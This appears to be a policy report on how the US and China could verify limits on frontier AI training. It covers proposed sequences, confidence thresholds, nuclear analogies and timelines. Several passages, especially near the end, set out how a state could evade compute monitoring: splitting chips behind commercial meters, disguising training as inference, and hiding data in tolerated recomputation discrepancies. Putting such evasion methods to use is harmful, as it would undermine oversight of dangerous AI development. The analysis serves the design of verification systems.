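Amodo Design reports that on July 28, 2026, leading figures at all the major AI developers sent a letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI development. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In a 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP points out that the signatories did not justify their claims in detail and that their request could cover many different policies.

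The letter adds political support for verification but does not propose an order of steps. It also points toward a different rule from the example limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. In IFP's version of pacing, the government would define which kinds of automated research are too risky. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers or making AI safer. A verifier would have to distinguish an AI system designing its successor from one writing software for a bank. Both workloads may be largely inference, so a classifier that only separates training from inference would not be enough.

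### IFP's program for building the equipment

IFP's report has 23 recommendations, six of them about verification. The central one is to create an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department. The consortium would first decide what it wants to verify about AI workloads and by when, then draw up a roadmap and pay technical teams. IFP thinks philanthropists could set up the consortium alone, but that rival AI companies may not cooperate closely unless the government takes the lead.

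Engineers would also need hardware they are allowed to open and break. A rack-scale AI system can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. IFP therefore wants AI companies and cloud providers to donate equipment to shared testbeds.

The consortium would offer two kinds of prizes. Small ones would go to anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as classifying workloads from sensor readings or speeding up cryptographic proofs. These entrants would get no money or hardware in advance.

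The larger competition, an "adversarial grand challenge", would give each selected team a budget and a cluster that draws less than one megawatt. The teams would run real AI workloads and make mock agreements about how to use their chips. They would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had broken one.

An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so one megawatt would run about 700 of them, which could reach the example limit in about six weeks. A team could therefore break the example rule at full scale, whereas the published tests of disguised training used single chips or small servers. The teams would still be weaker opponents than a state, and IFP wants intelligence agencies to join the red-teaming at the next stage.

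That stage is a pilot data center where all the components work together. It should run frontier AI workloads at a reasonable cost and give the consortium's members a complete reference design. IFP expects this to take a series of pilots but sets no figure for the cost or for the number of violations the data center must catch.

Other agencies would work alongside the consortium. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would build complete prototypes, as it did for nuclear test monitoring under Project Vela in the 1960s. The National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centers with satellites, infrared sensors and supply-chain records. IFP expects these agencies to do much of the verification if governments make a deal before the other tools are ready.

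### Plan A's treaty-first sequence

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, starts with the treaty. The project, a US nonprofit, presents it as a recommendation in the form of a story, not as a prediction. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives its authors' estimates of the chance that it happens as 3 to 15 percent. In the story, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. The steps are:

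1. Data center owners and their suppliers, including chip factories, publicly declare large purchases and sales. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents go first. Within a year, the accounting covers every company with more than about 2,800, or 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power.
2. Each side sends inspectors to the other's sites, until each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power.
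3. Meanwhile, all new training stops. Companies may keep running existing models, and both sides add devices to each other's data centers to verify that nobody is training new ones.
4. Most other countries join by the end of the first year.
5. In 2030, training restarts under shared rules, with almost all AI research open to outsiders.

In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, puts more emphasis on moving chips. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers that the other side can inspect. Alexander estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

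Even a 1 percent gap would be large. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 percent of the world total, 1 percent is 2.8 million, enough to reach the example limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 minutes. A single company just below the reporting threshold could reach it in ten days. Plan A's accounting therefore couldn't enforce the example rule.

The AI Futures Project instead aims to keep any secret project much smaller than the monitored ones. According to Alexander, it estimates that a state with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve, because more efficient training would make the hidden chips more dangerous.

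The equipment is another weak point. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the story moves from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Plan A's first year avoids some of this problem by banning all new training, so inspectors don't have to tell a permitted run from a forbidden one. They still have to tell training from inference.

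### Orders based on the type of agreement

Ansari divides the work into three layers according to who has to agree. Domestic regulation comes first, then a bilateral agreement, then a multilateral treaty. This order is based on how mature the mechanisms needed for each layer are.

This order helps because each layer can supply information to the next. A government that already keeps a registry of chips at home can declare its entries to a rival. But a regulator might design the registry for companies it can fine or prosecute, and a rival state would need stronger evidence that the entries were true.

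The scheme from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also implies that the verification hardware would have to come first, since the neutral data center would have little to check until equipment in the other data centers produced trustworthy records. The initiative argues that states can lower the later costs and security risks through near-term research and policy.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026) offers a starting point that researchers from both countries have already accepted. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. The paper proposes first turning the goals of an agreement into concrete, checkable claims. It then discusses three complementary ways of checking them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how the two countries could do research that both trust. It leaves the choice of arrangements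 to further research, testing, and talks with public authorities and industry.

| Proposal | Order of steps | Condition for moving on | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Goals and roadmap; testbeds and prizes; adversarial challenge; verifiable data center | Judges select teams for the challenge; no numerical pass mark for the data center | US agencies, AI companies, philanthropists |
| AI Futures Project (Plan A) | Declarations and inspections, with a training pause and retrofits; wider membership; monitored training | Each side is confident that the other hides no more than about 1% of computing power | The United States and China, then most other states |
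| Ansari | Domestic, bilateral, then multilateral rules | The mechanisms for the next layer are mature enough | National regulators, pairs of states, then a treaty body |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Verification hardware at existing sites; neutral data center | Both parts must work before full checks can begin | Data center operators and states |
| Shih and colleagues | Checkable claims; research and testing; practical arrangements | Both countries accept the arrangements | Researchers, public authorities, industry |

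Only the AI Futures Project attaches a number to a condition, and that number measures hidden chips, not the performance of the equipment.

### What has started

Current efforts are small compared with these plans. IFP found no organization with a mandate to make the technology ready in time, and reported that, "by some optimistic measures", barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification.

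Engineers have begun the early steps without waiting for a consortium. Besides Amodo Design's recomputation pilot and Lucid Computing's testbed, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* lists an Amodo Design prototype that limits the data each tray of chips can send, and prototype network taps from both Amodo Design and Ulyssean. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could tell which weights produced them.

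Less money has been promised than the plans require. Alexander recommends grants to organizations developing Plan A's monitoring technology but doesn't give amounts. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. That is more than the $84 million IFP considers the minimum, but it would fund the whole office, and a discussion draft doesn't provide any money.

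Diplomacy has also begun. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes government talks on AI as one of the main results of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The Center for American Progress proposed using a September meeting to start on pacing, followed by a joint statement from the two presidents. Such talks could settle what a pilot should verify, but they don't give either country access to the other's data centers.

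### Inspections first or technology first

Scher and Thiergart argue for starting with inspections because access is available sooner than technology. Waiting is also risky because chips sold in the meantime may end up where later inspectors cannot trace them.

The argument for developing technology first is that inspections alone can support only crude rules. IFP warns that an agreement made today would probably need large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns, so "pacing" could become a euphemism for a pause. In Plan A's first year, for example, honest developers have to stop training along with everyone else. With better equipment, states could forbid the most dangerous work and allow the rest.

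Friedman would also start with inspections, but on a much smaller scale than Plan A. The first agreement would contain narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side could reverse, withdrawal periods and a way to settle disputes. The two sides could, for example, notify each other of certain activities and give inspectors managed access to declared civilian clusters. Friedman's reason is that monitoring can reveal that a state has broken a promise but can't give it a reason to keep one as technology and leaders change. A small agreement would let both governments learn whether they can cooperate before much depends on it.

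A visit to a declared civilian cluster provides no evidence about a secret military one. Friedman's version is therefore useful for practicing inspections but poorly suited to enforcing a compute limit.

Inspections and research on verification technology can proceed separately because they have different requirements. Governments can fund the research now, without a rival's permission. Inspections need that permission but little new equipment, so governments can begin counting chips whenever they agree on access.

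### Retrofits or new chips

The main argument for retrofits is that a treaty would have to cover existing chips. Operators could start with taps at the boundary of a data center, and Cankaya expects they would have to phase in taps on the internal links.

Bandwidth limits on the links between chips may be even simpler to retrofit than taps, because they only restrict how much traffic passes and don't have to record or fingerprint it. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from inference. The limits would need regular retesting because developers keep finding training methods that require less communication.

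New chips can carry their protection with them, so a chip with a secure meter could still report its work after being moved. New chips would also soon make up most of the world's supply if production kept growing. In Plan A, the total rises from about 280 million H100-equivalents in the first year of the deal to 60 billion in 2034, when the original chips would provide less than half a percent of all computing power.

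Operators can also install taps and bandwidth limits around new chips, so that growth is not a reason to wait. Retrofits are the better first investment because an agreement could use them without a new generation of chips. Work on secure chips should still start early, since designers must settle a chip's features long before it goes on sale. The adversarial trials should come before mass production.

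### One country's pilot or a joint one

IFP's consortium would be mostly American. A national pilot can start without a diplomatic agreement, and US companies may show their data centers to US officials more readily than to Chinese officials. Intelligence agencies could also test the equipment by attacking it without revealing their methods to a rival.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls for a deliberately modest approach, "AI safety in parallel". For verification, this could mean that each country builds and tests equipment at home and the two compare what they are willing to share, without either having to open a sensitive site.

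A pilot run by one country alone could produce equipment that works but that the other country refuses to accept, especially if the first country's intelligence agencies had helped test it. Shih and colleagues therefore treat mutually trusted research as a separate topic. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also depends on early agreement between the two countries, because they would lead the coalition that restricts AI training.

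IFP partly accepts this argument. It also recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop technical capacity together.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the first prototypes national but publish their designs before they become hard to change. Each country could then build its own copy and try to defeat it. A joint test should come before either government orders thousands of devices, because a Chinese objection to the basic design would cost far less to fix in a prototype than in hundreds of data centers.

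### One reference design or several

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes one detailed design and asks specialists to agree on it or say where they disagree. The field has so few people that spreading them across several designs could leave every design unfinished. A shared design would also let one team build a tap while another builds the recomputation system, and the two should fit together.

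Amodo Design would like many more teams to build their own reference designs, each for a specific claim, so that governments have a choice when they decide what to verify. Having several designs also protects against a shared mistake, which is why Baker and colleagues wanted six largely independent layers of evidence.

IFP would pursue several approaches in parallel at the research stage, then produce a complete reference design for the pilot data center. That order makes sense if the teams agree early on how the parts exchange data and how red teams will test them. They could then replace a tap that failed its trial without redesigning everything around it. If they agreed on a single design before the trials, they might choose the one with the best documentation instead of the one that is hardest to defeat.

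### A combined sequence

The table below merges the proposals into one order. Steps that wait for nothing can all start at once.

| Step | Who would act | Must wait for | Can run alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a rule and the claims to verify | Governments, with advice from companies and engineers | Nothing | Component research and intelligence work |
| Develop and bench-test components, including secure chips | Companies, universities, DARPA, NSF | Nothing | All other early steps |
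| Search for undeclared data centers | Each state's intelligence agencies | Nothing | Every other step |
| Set up shared testbeds | A consortium and hardware donors | Money or donated hardware | Component research |
| Register chips at home | National regulators | Domestic legal authority | Research and diplomacy |
| Run adversarial trials | Independent red teams | Testbeds, working prototypes, and pass marks based on a draft rule | Domestic registration and diplomacy |
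| Build a verifiable data center | A consortium | Components that have passed their trials | Joint tests of single components |
| Test equipment jointly | Researchers from both states | Permission from both governments, and designs that both can examine | The pilot data center |
| Exchange declarations and count chips | Inspectors from both states | An agreement on access | All work on equipment |
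| Retrofit declared data centers | Operators, under inspection by both states | A successful pilot, joint tests, a list of sites, and enough devices | Continued chip counts |
| Allow training under a verified limit | Both states | Working retrofits, and a low enough estimate of hidden computing power | Admission of other states |
| Rely on security features inside new chips | Chipmakers and both states | Successful trials and a new generation of chips | Continued use of retrofits |

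Only the last few steps depend on nearly all the others. If a crisis led to an agreement before the pilot data center was finished, the two states could still exchange declarations and count chips. They would then have to choose between a broad halt to training and a targeted limit they couldn't yet check.

The first step, deciding which violations matter, is the cheapest and the one the most other work depends on, because a red team exercise can't have a meaningful pass mark without it.

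## How much confidence states would need before relying on verification

Engineers can measure how often a verification system catches a hidden training run, but whether that rate is high enough depends on how much risk a government will accept in return for a treaty. Governments faced the same choice in nuclear arms control, and politics shaped their decisions at least as much as technology did.

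### The 1963 test-ban talks

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

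Neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a technical expert. If seismometers had detected 100 ambiguous events in a year and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 3 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 7 percent chance. Each government was judging how much uncertainty it could accept, and each inspection was also a chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

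Opponents of a full ban also used a real technical problem. A bomb that explodes in a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, explains that opponents could choose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and call any remaining risk unacceptable, while supporters could stress how hard such a test would be to carry out. Daley expects the same argument over compute limits, and expects some politicians to claim that demands meant to block a treaty are engineering requirements.

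A comparison of treaties also suggests that politics matters a great deal. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, based on features such as the depth of inspectors' access. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones. But the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored 59. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of bilateral treaties to the two powers being equally able and willing to demand strict checks. The scores depend on the weights the researchers chose, and they describe the treaties' rules, not how many violations inspectors caught.

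### Four quantities

The IAEA has already quantified a similar standard. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed values in 1977 for the amount of nuclear material that matters, the time to detection, and the probabilities of detection and of a false alarm. The agency accepted these values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements.

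A compute treaty would need the same four. The values below are only illustrations for the example rule.

| Quantity | Meaning | Possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Size of violation that matters | The smallest violation the system must be able to catch | A hidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Probability of detection | The chance of catching a violation of that size | 95% |
| Time to detection | How long the violation can continue before the verifier has enough evidence to act | Less than half the length of the run |
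| Tolerable false accusations | How often the verifier may wrongly accuse an honest state | Once in ten years |

A false accusation is more serious than a false alarm. If sensors raise 100 false alarms a year and investigators can explain 99 of them, the remaining one could still lead to a false accusation. Better investigation can therefore make a noisy sensor acceptable, but it takes time, which delays detection.

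Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives a rare argument for a specific deadline. A developer shouldn't start a run so long that a later run with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. The longest run worth starting lasts about 1/*g* years, where *g* is the combined yearly growth rate of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Parshall assumes that a strict treaty would slow these to 6, 50 and 3 percent a year:

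1 / (ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2 years

Parshall aims to discover hidden computing within two years, with 95 percent probability. At today's faster rates of progress in hardware and algorithms, the formula behind that deadline gives less than nine months. Even nine months may be too long, since a developer could finish a training run just before inspectors arrived. Daley points out that a verifier that finds a run after someone has copied the finished model learns what happened but gets no warning.

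### One search, two violations

The same satellite search can be good enough to detect one violation and useless for another. Suppose analysts check images of a whole country once a month, and inspectors reach a suspicious site a month later.

In the first case, a state secretly performs 10²⁷ FLOP over two years. Parshall calculates that this would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier for the example rule, the state would need about twice as many chips, which would be even easier to find.

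In the second case, a state runs 1,000 H100s for 29 days and just reaches the example limit. The site would draw about 1.6 megawatts, by Parshall's figures. The monthly detection rates in the table are assumptions.

| | Large, slow violation | Small, fast violation |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Power | 32 megawatts | 1.6 megawatts |
| Length of run | 2 years | 29 days |
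| Chance that one monthly search finds the site | 30% | 3% |
| Searches early enough for inspectors to stop the run | 23 | 0 |
| Chance of stopping the run | More than 99.9% | 0% |

For the large run, nine searches would have a 96 percent chance of finding the site. Inspectors would arrive by the tenth month, with more than half of the run still to go. The small run would end before inspectors arrived, even if satellites spotted it on the first day. Sharper images wouldn't solve this problem, because the verifier would need to search every week and send inspectors within days.

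False accusations also become harder to avoid as the violation shrinks. A state might hide the large run inside an existing factory, but Parshall counts only about fifty US industrial sites that use enough power to conceal it, so inspectors could visit them all. The small run could be split into 63 groups of 16 chips, each behind the electricity meter of an ordinary business. About 943,000 US commercial buildings use more power on average than one such group. Inspectors choosing among them at random would have to make about 44,000 visits to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one group, whereas US workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

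Parshall shortens the list by assuming that a host must use at least five times as much power as the chips it hides, because chips using more than a fifth of the host's power would be noticeable. Even with the shorter list, inspectors would have less than a month. Under these assumptions, the search could support a treaty against very large secret projects, but not one with the example limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

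### Which nuclear methods transfer to AI

AI researchers often borrow from nuclear verification without saying which kind they mean. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. The IAEA checks that a country isn't diverting material from its civilian nuclear program. States use arms control verification to judge whether their treaty partners are complying, with methods ranging from intrusive inspections to entirely remote monitoring. A compute treaty would probably need both, since inspectors would check declared data centers while each state looked for secret ones.

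Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 IAEA tools by the technical difficulty of an AI version, the institutions it would need, who would support it and how soon it could start. Three examples show the range:

- **Public information database: high feasibility.** The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other material twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or company.
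- **Voluntary reporting: medium.** AI companies already publish some information about their models, but they would have to agree to publish more.
- **Hardware inventories: low.** A central body would need the power to demand a list of all the equipment in each data center, and no such body exists.

These ratings measure how easily somebody could introduce a tool, not how well it would catch cheating. For the example rule, the inventory would be the most useful of the three, because the number of chips limits how much computing a site can do. Its low rating has little to do with engineering. A public database might reveal clues to a secret data center, but finding none would prove little. Krawec therefore recommends the IAEA's approach of comparing a state's own reports with inspection results and outside information.

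The IAEA also relies heavily on cameras, seals and other equipment that works between inspectors' visits. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. For a multilateral AI treaty, they propose a new organization to continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would visit when the data showed an anomaly or a member state asked, and would routinely visit the most important sites.

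The most useful proposal is to let an anomaly trigger a challenge inspection automatically. States have not requested these inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator. An automatic trigger would avoid this problem, but the parties would first have to agree on how unusual a reading must be. A lower threshold would catch smaller violations but send inspectors to more compliant sites. Negotiators would repeat the 1963 argument, this time over where to set the threshold.

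Andersson Sundén and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison with older treaties has limits. The rules for chemical weapons inspections have largely remained in place since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Unlike sarin, AI chips have civilian uses. Inspectors with the right skills could earn several times as much in industry.

### Why stronger monitoring can make agreement harder

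A government that wants more certainty will usually ask for more access. But access to a data center could show a rival how quickly the host state can mobilize its chips and which sites are used for national security work. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave more uncertainty, and opponents of the treaty use the uncertainty to demand more access. Better AI makes this worse, because a rival could store harmless-looking data now and extract secrets from it years later.

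Daley suggests letting the inspected state check exactly what the monitoring equipment collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers would limit arguments over hypothetical ways to cheat by testing them under threat models that both sides had accepted in advance, and by publishing the uncertainty in their results. A panel that both states trust could handle the sensitive tests. Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it. The two states would also have to agree on a panel, which may be nearly as hard as agreeing on a treaty.

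### Is imperfect verification enough?

One view is that verification only has to make cheating not worth the risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* notes that no arms control system has ever been completely safe against cheating. It argues that a US-Russian agreement monitored only by satellite would leave some uncertainty but would still make deception more expensive, and would be easier to negotiate than one with on-site inspections. Panda and McKeon likewise advise against planning around the worst case. A government that insists on ruling out every such case will reject any system that engineers can build.

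*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that preparation could reduce the problems of AI verification to levels that states managed in nuclear arms control. It recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps states could later close quickly. Overlapping evidence, such as that from the six layers in Baker's later design study, would also give a cheater more to hide.

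Others think the nuclear standard is too loose for AI. A few hidden warheads would rarely change the balance between two large nuclear powers, but a hidden AI project might give one state a lasting advantage over the others. Scher and colleagues propose strict limits because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, so even one successful violation could be catastrophic. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that the two countries don't need to trust each other, but argues that restraint is rational only if each is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too.

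The two sides largely disagree about how much a cheater could gain. Suppose a successful violation is worth *G* to a state, and being caught in time costs it *L*, for example because its rival resumes training. If the probability of detection is *p*, the state loses on average by cheating when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, a detection rate just above 50 percent is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is ten times the loss, the rate must exceed 91 percent, and if it is a hundred times the loss, 99 percent. Late detection deters less, because the state keeps what it gained. In that case, even certain detection won't deter a state whose gain is greater than its loss.

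Whether an AI lead would be that valuable depends partly on whether AI would undermine nuclear deterrence, which tests of network taps or power sensors cannot settle. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that a state with much better AI would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, which would limit its power over nuclear-armed rivals. But if AI did undermine deterrence, the leading state might be able to dominate the others.

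The confidence states need also depends on the kind of agreement. Daley considers a treaty that would let both countries keep developing AI but require them to declare large training runs and allow monitoring. A state would gain less by breaking this treaty than by secretly exceeding a cap that its rival obeyed, so imperfect verification could be enough for a first agreement like this. It would not be enough for a strict cap if a secret run of a few weeks could produce a decisive advantage. Daley also warns that a state that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to join even the weaker agreement.

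### What the United States and China could settle first

Shih and colleagues think verification could make more US-Chinese cooperation possible on cross-border risks. But some mechanisms are more mature than others, and the two countries would still have to agree on arrangements.

Political opportunities may pass before this work is finished. AMC Insights (2025), a publication of Uppsala University's center for nuclear disarmament, notes that opportunities for disarmament open and close within months, so verification tools must exist beforehand. Panda and McKeon also recommend preparing early, even when an agreement looks unlikely.

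An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI can't wait that long and proposes short cycles of tests, perhaps starting with separate exercises in each country. The exercises would measure what each system can detect, how quickly it gives warning and what secrets it leaks. The two governments could compare the results before either committed to a numerical confidence requirement that it would find hard to give up.

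## How many years the path would take

Published estimates of how long it would take to build AI verification range from about one year to ten. Much of the disagreement comes from estimating the time to different milestones, which are years apart. Some estimates are for a prototype, others for a device that can withstand a hostile state, and others for a system running in hundreds of data centers. The main remaining question is whether a treaty would need new AI chips. Adding up the published stages gives roughly three to five years from the start of a serious program for retrofits, and seven to ten for new chips.

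### The published estimates

The oldest estimate comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the US think tank CNAS. It proposes a hardened security module for every high-end AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running without valid, up-to-date software and, where required, a license. CNAS expects leading chip firms to take 18 months to four years to develop it. Ansari, citing the same work, adds four years for the feature to become widespread, for a total of six to eight years or more.

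In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimated that custom verification chips would take six to ten years, including specification, design, mathematical checks of the design, manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters. They favor a different method that works with existing chips, and expect a deployable proof of concept in about three years.

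The shortest estimates are for retrofits. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay based on about a week of research, suggests that the first effective measures would take a year.

| Source | Date | Estimate | Endpoint | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
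| CNAS | January 2024 | 18 months to 4 years | Security features for AI chips developed | Leading chip firms do the work |
| flexHEG memo | August 2024 | About 16 months | Compelling prototypes | A concerted effort |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | July 2025 | "Within a few years" | Verification working in existing data centers | Serious effort and purpose-built devices |
| Ansari | April 2026 | 6 to 8 years or more | New chip mechanisms in widespread use | CNAS's development time, then 4 years of deployment |
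| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | June 2026 | 6 to 10 years | Custom chips certified and installed | All stages from specification onward |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | June 2026 | About 3 years | Deployable proof of concept on existing chips | Researchers solve 13 open problems |
| *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* | June 2026 | Weeks or months | Retrofit installed | A design requirement, not a forecast |
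| Astral Codex Ten | July 2026 | 1 to 2 years | Plan A's monitoring technology ready | Inspectors have access to the data centers |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | Undated | About 1 year, then perhaps 2 | First retrofits, then sturdier features on chips | Work starts before or early in an agreement |

In the summary of their report, Baker and colleagues write that states could "eventually" verify compliance, but they don't estimate how many years that would take or how long it would take to solve each research problem they list. They expect whistleblower programs and other methods that rely on people to need relatively little preparation.

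The estimates in the table are not all independent. Ansari's figure is CNAS's figure plus time for deployment. Alexander was summarizing a plan he had helped write, and he had recently recommended grants to organizations building the technology.

Authors also tend to give the shortest times to the approach they favor. The flexHEG memo's date has passed without a published prototype of the complete device. The essay on slowing training is a partial exception to this tendency. Its writer first concluded that nobody had shown the strongest retrofits to be feasible at short notice, but in a later note judged them feasible and expected some prototypes within months.

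### Matching the endpoints

The estimates look more consistent when grouped by endpoint.

| Endpoint | Retrofits | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | A few months to 3 years | About 16 months |
| Device ready for use | 1 to 2 years | 18 months to 4 years |
| System deployed | A few years | 6 to 10 years |

The flexHEG memo's 16 months and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' ten years are compatible because the 16 months cover only a prototype, which doesn't have to be certified or installed in every cluster. The middle row is the least certain because whether a system is "ready" depends on which adversary it has to withstand.

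CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings and proposes introducing the technology in stages. Firmware updates on exported chips would come first, followed by tamper-evident chips for places that inspectors can sometimes visit. Later generations would move toward full tamper-proofing. The 18-month figure is therefore more plausible for tamper-evident chips than for chips that a state can attack in private for years.

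CNAS was also thinking mainly of US export controls. China couldn't necessarily trust a chip that the United States can still trust after selling it abroad. Openly published designs would help, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect them to take even longer than other custom chips because countries would have to agree on the design.

Alexander's estimate of one to two years also assumes a modest goal. In Plan A's first year, which Hamamoto describes as deliberately crude, the equipment only has to show that nobody is training AI. Equipment that could also measure permitted training, as the example rule requires, would probably take longer to develop.

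### Adding up the stages

The table below sums the published lengths of the stages in each path. Most of the estimates leave out an adversarial trial, so the table adds one lasting 18 months, the planned length of Lucid Computing's testbed project. A trial for a treaty could take longer, although it might overlap with development.

| Stage | New chips | Retrofits |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 1.5 to 4 years | 1 to 2 years |
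| Deployment | 4 years | 0.1 to 1 year |
| Total without a trial | 5.5 to 8 years | 1.1 to 3 years |
| Adversarial trial | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Total with a trial | 7 to 9.5 years | 2.6 to 4.5 years |
| Finish, if work starts in January 2027 | January 2034 to mid-2036 | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets the shortest deployment time for retrofits, requiring that installation take weeks or months. The longest is in Plan A, where both sides install their devices over one year. Even a year may be too short for the links inside large data centers, where Cankaya expects a phased introduction.

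The total time for new chips with a trial falls within Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' range of six to ten years. Their estimate includes certification, which may explain much of the gap between their upper figure and Ansari's. If so, the two estimates roughly agree, although neither is based on a chipmaker's detailed schedule.

Their own method would take longer to deploy than the other retrofits. Before training starts, the developer would publish fingerprints of the data, the starting weights and the model's design. During training, it would also publish fingerprints of intermediate results, while network taps recorded the traffic between machines. An auditor could then pick a step, and the developer would prove, without revealing the model, that it followed the declared procedure. A proof of concept would take three years, and adding the same trial and deployment times brings the total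 to between 4.6 and 5.5 years.

That total covers only part of the problem, because the method doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the method would add about 2 to 10 percent to the developer's training costs, mostly to make the arithmetic repeatable. They report a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a small model on eight H100s, but the costs at frontier scale are projections.

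All these totals count from the start of the work, so a later start means a later finish. If chip firms had begun when CNAS published its estimate in January 2024, they might have finished development between mid-2025 and the start of 2028. More than two years after that estimate, Ansari used the same durations and wrote that on-chip meters still lacked functional prototypes.

Waiting for a new chip generation can add further delay. Changing a chip usually takes more than two years, so a security feature whose development began in 2027 would probably miss the Feynman chips that Nvidia plans to release in 2028. If the next generation followed in 2030, four years of deployment would end in 2034, even if development took only 18 months. By contrast, engineers can add a small processor to some circuit boards within months and change firmware in one or two months.

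### What the quickest retrofits can do

The measures that governments could install soonest are the easiest to get around. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* assesses which measures they could install securely with a year's preparation, and how strict the harder ones would have to be to slow training substantially.

| Measure | Possible with a year's preparation? | Needed to slow training substantially |
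|---|---|---|
| Disconnect fast cables between racks | Yes | Not enough alone |
| Limit each rack's bandwidth | Yes | Not enough alone |
| Recompute a sample of outputs | Probably | Less than 0.01% of traffic can hide other data |
| Account for the computing or memory in use | Probably | More than 95% accounted for |
| Wipe memory | Maybe not | A wipe every few minutes |

Cutting the cables isn't enough because reinforcement learning needs little communication. Suppose a developer has 5 percent of its chips in secret data centers and the rest under monitoring. The monitored chips could generate answers, which would look like ordinary inference, and the secret chips could use the best answers to improve the model. In the prototypes discussed in the essay, about 1 percent of outputs could differ from the recomputed ones without raising suspicion. The developer could hide its best answers in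 that 1 percent.

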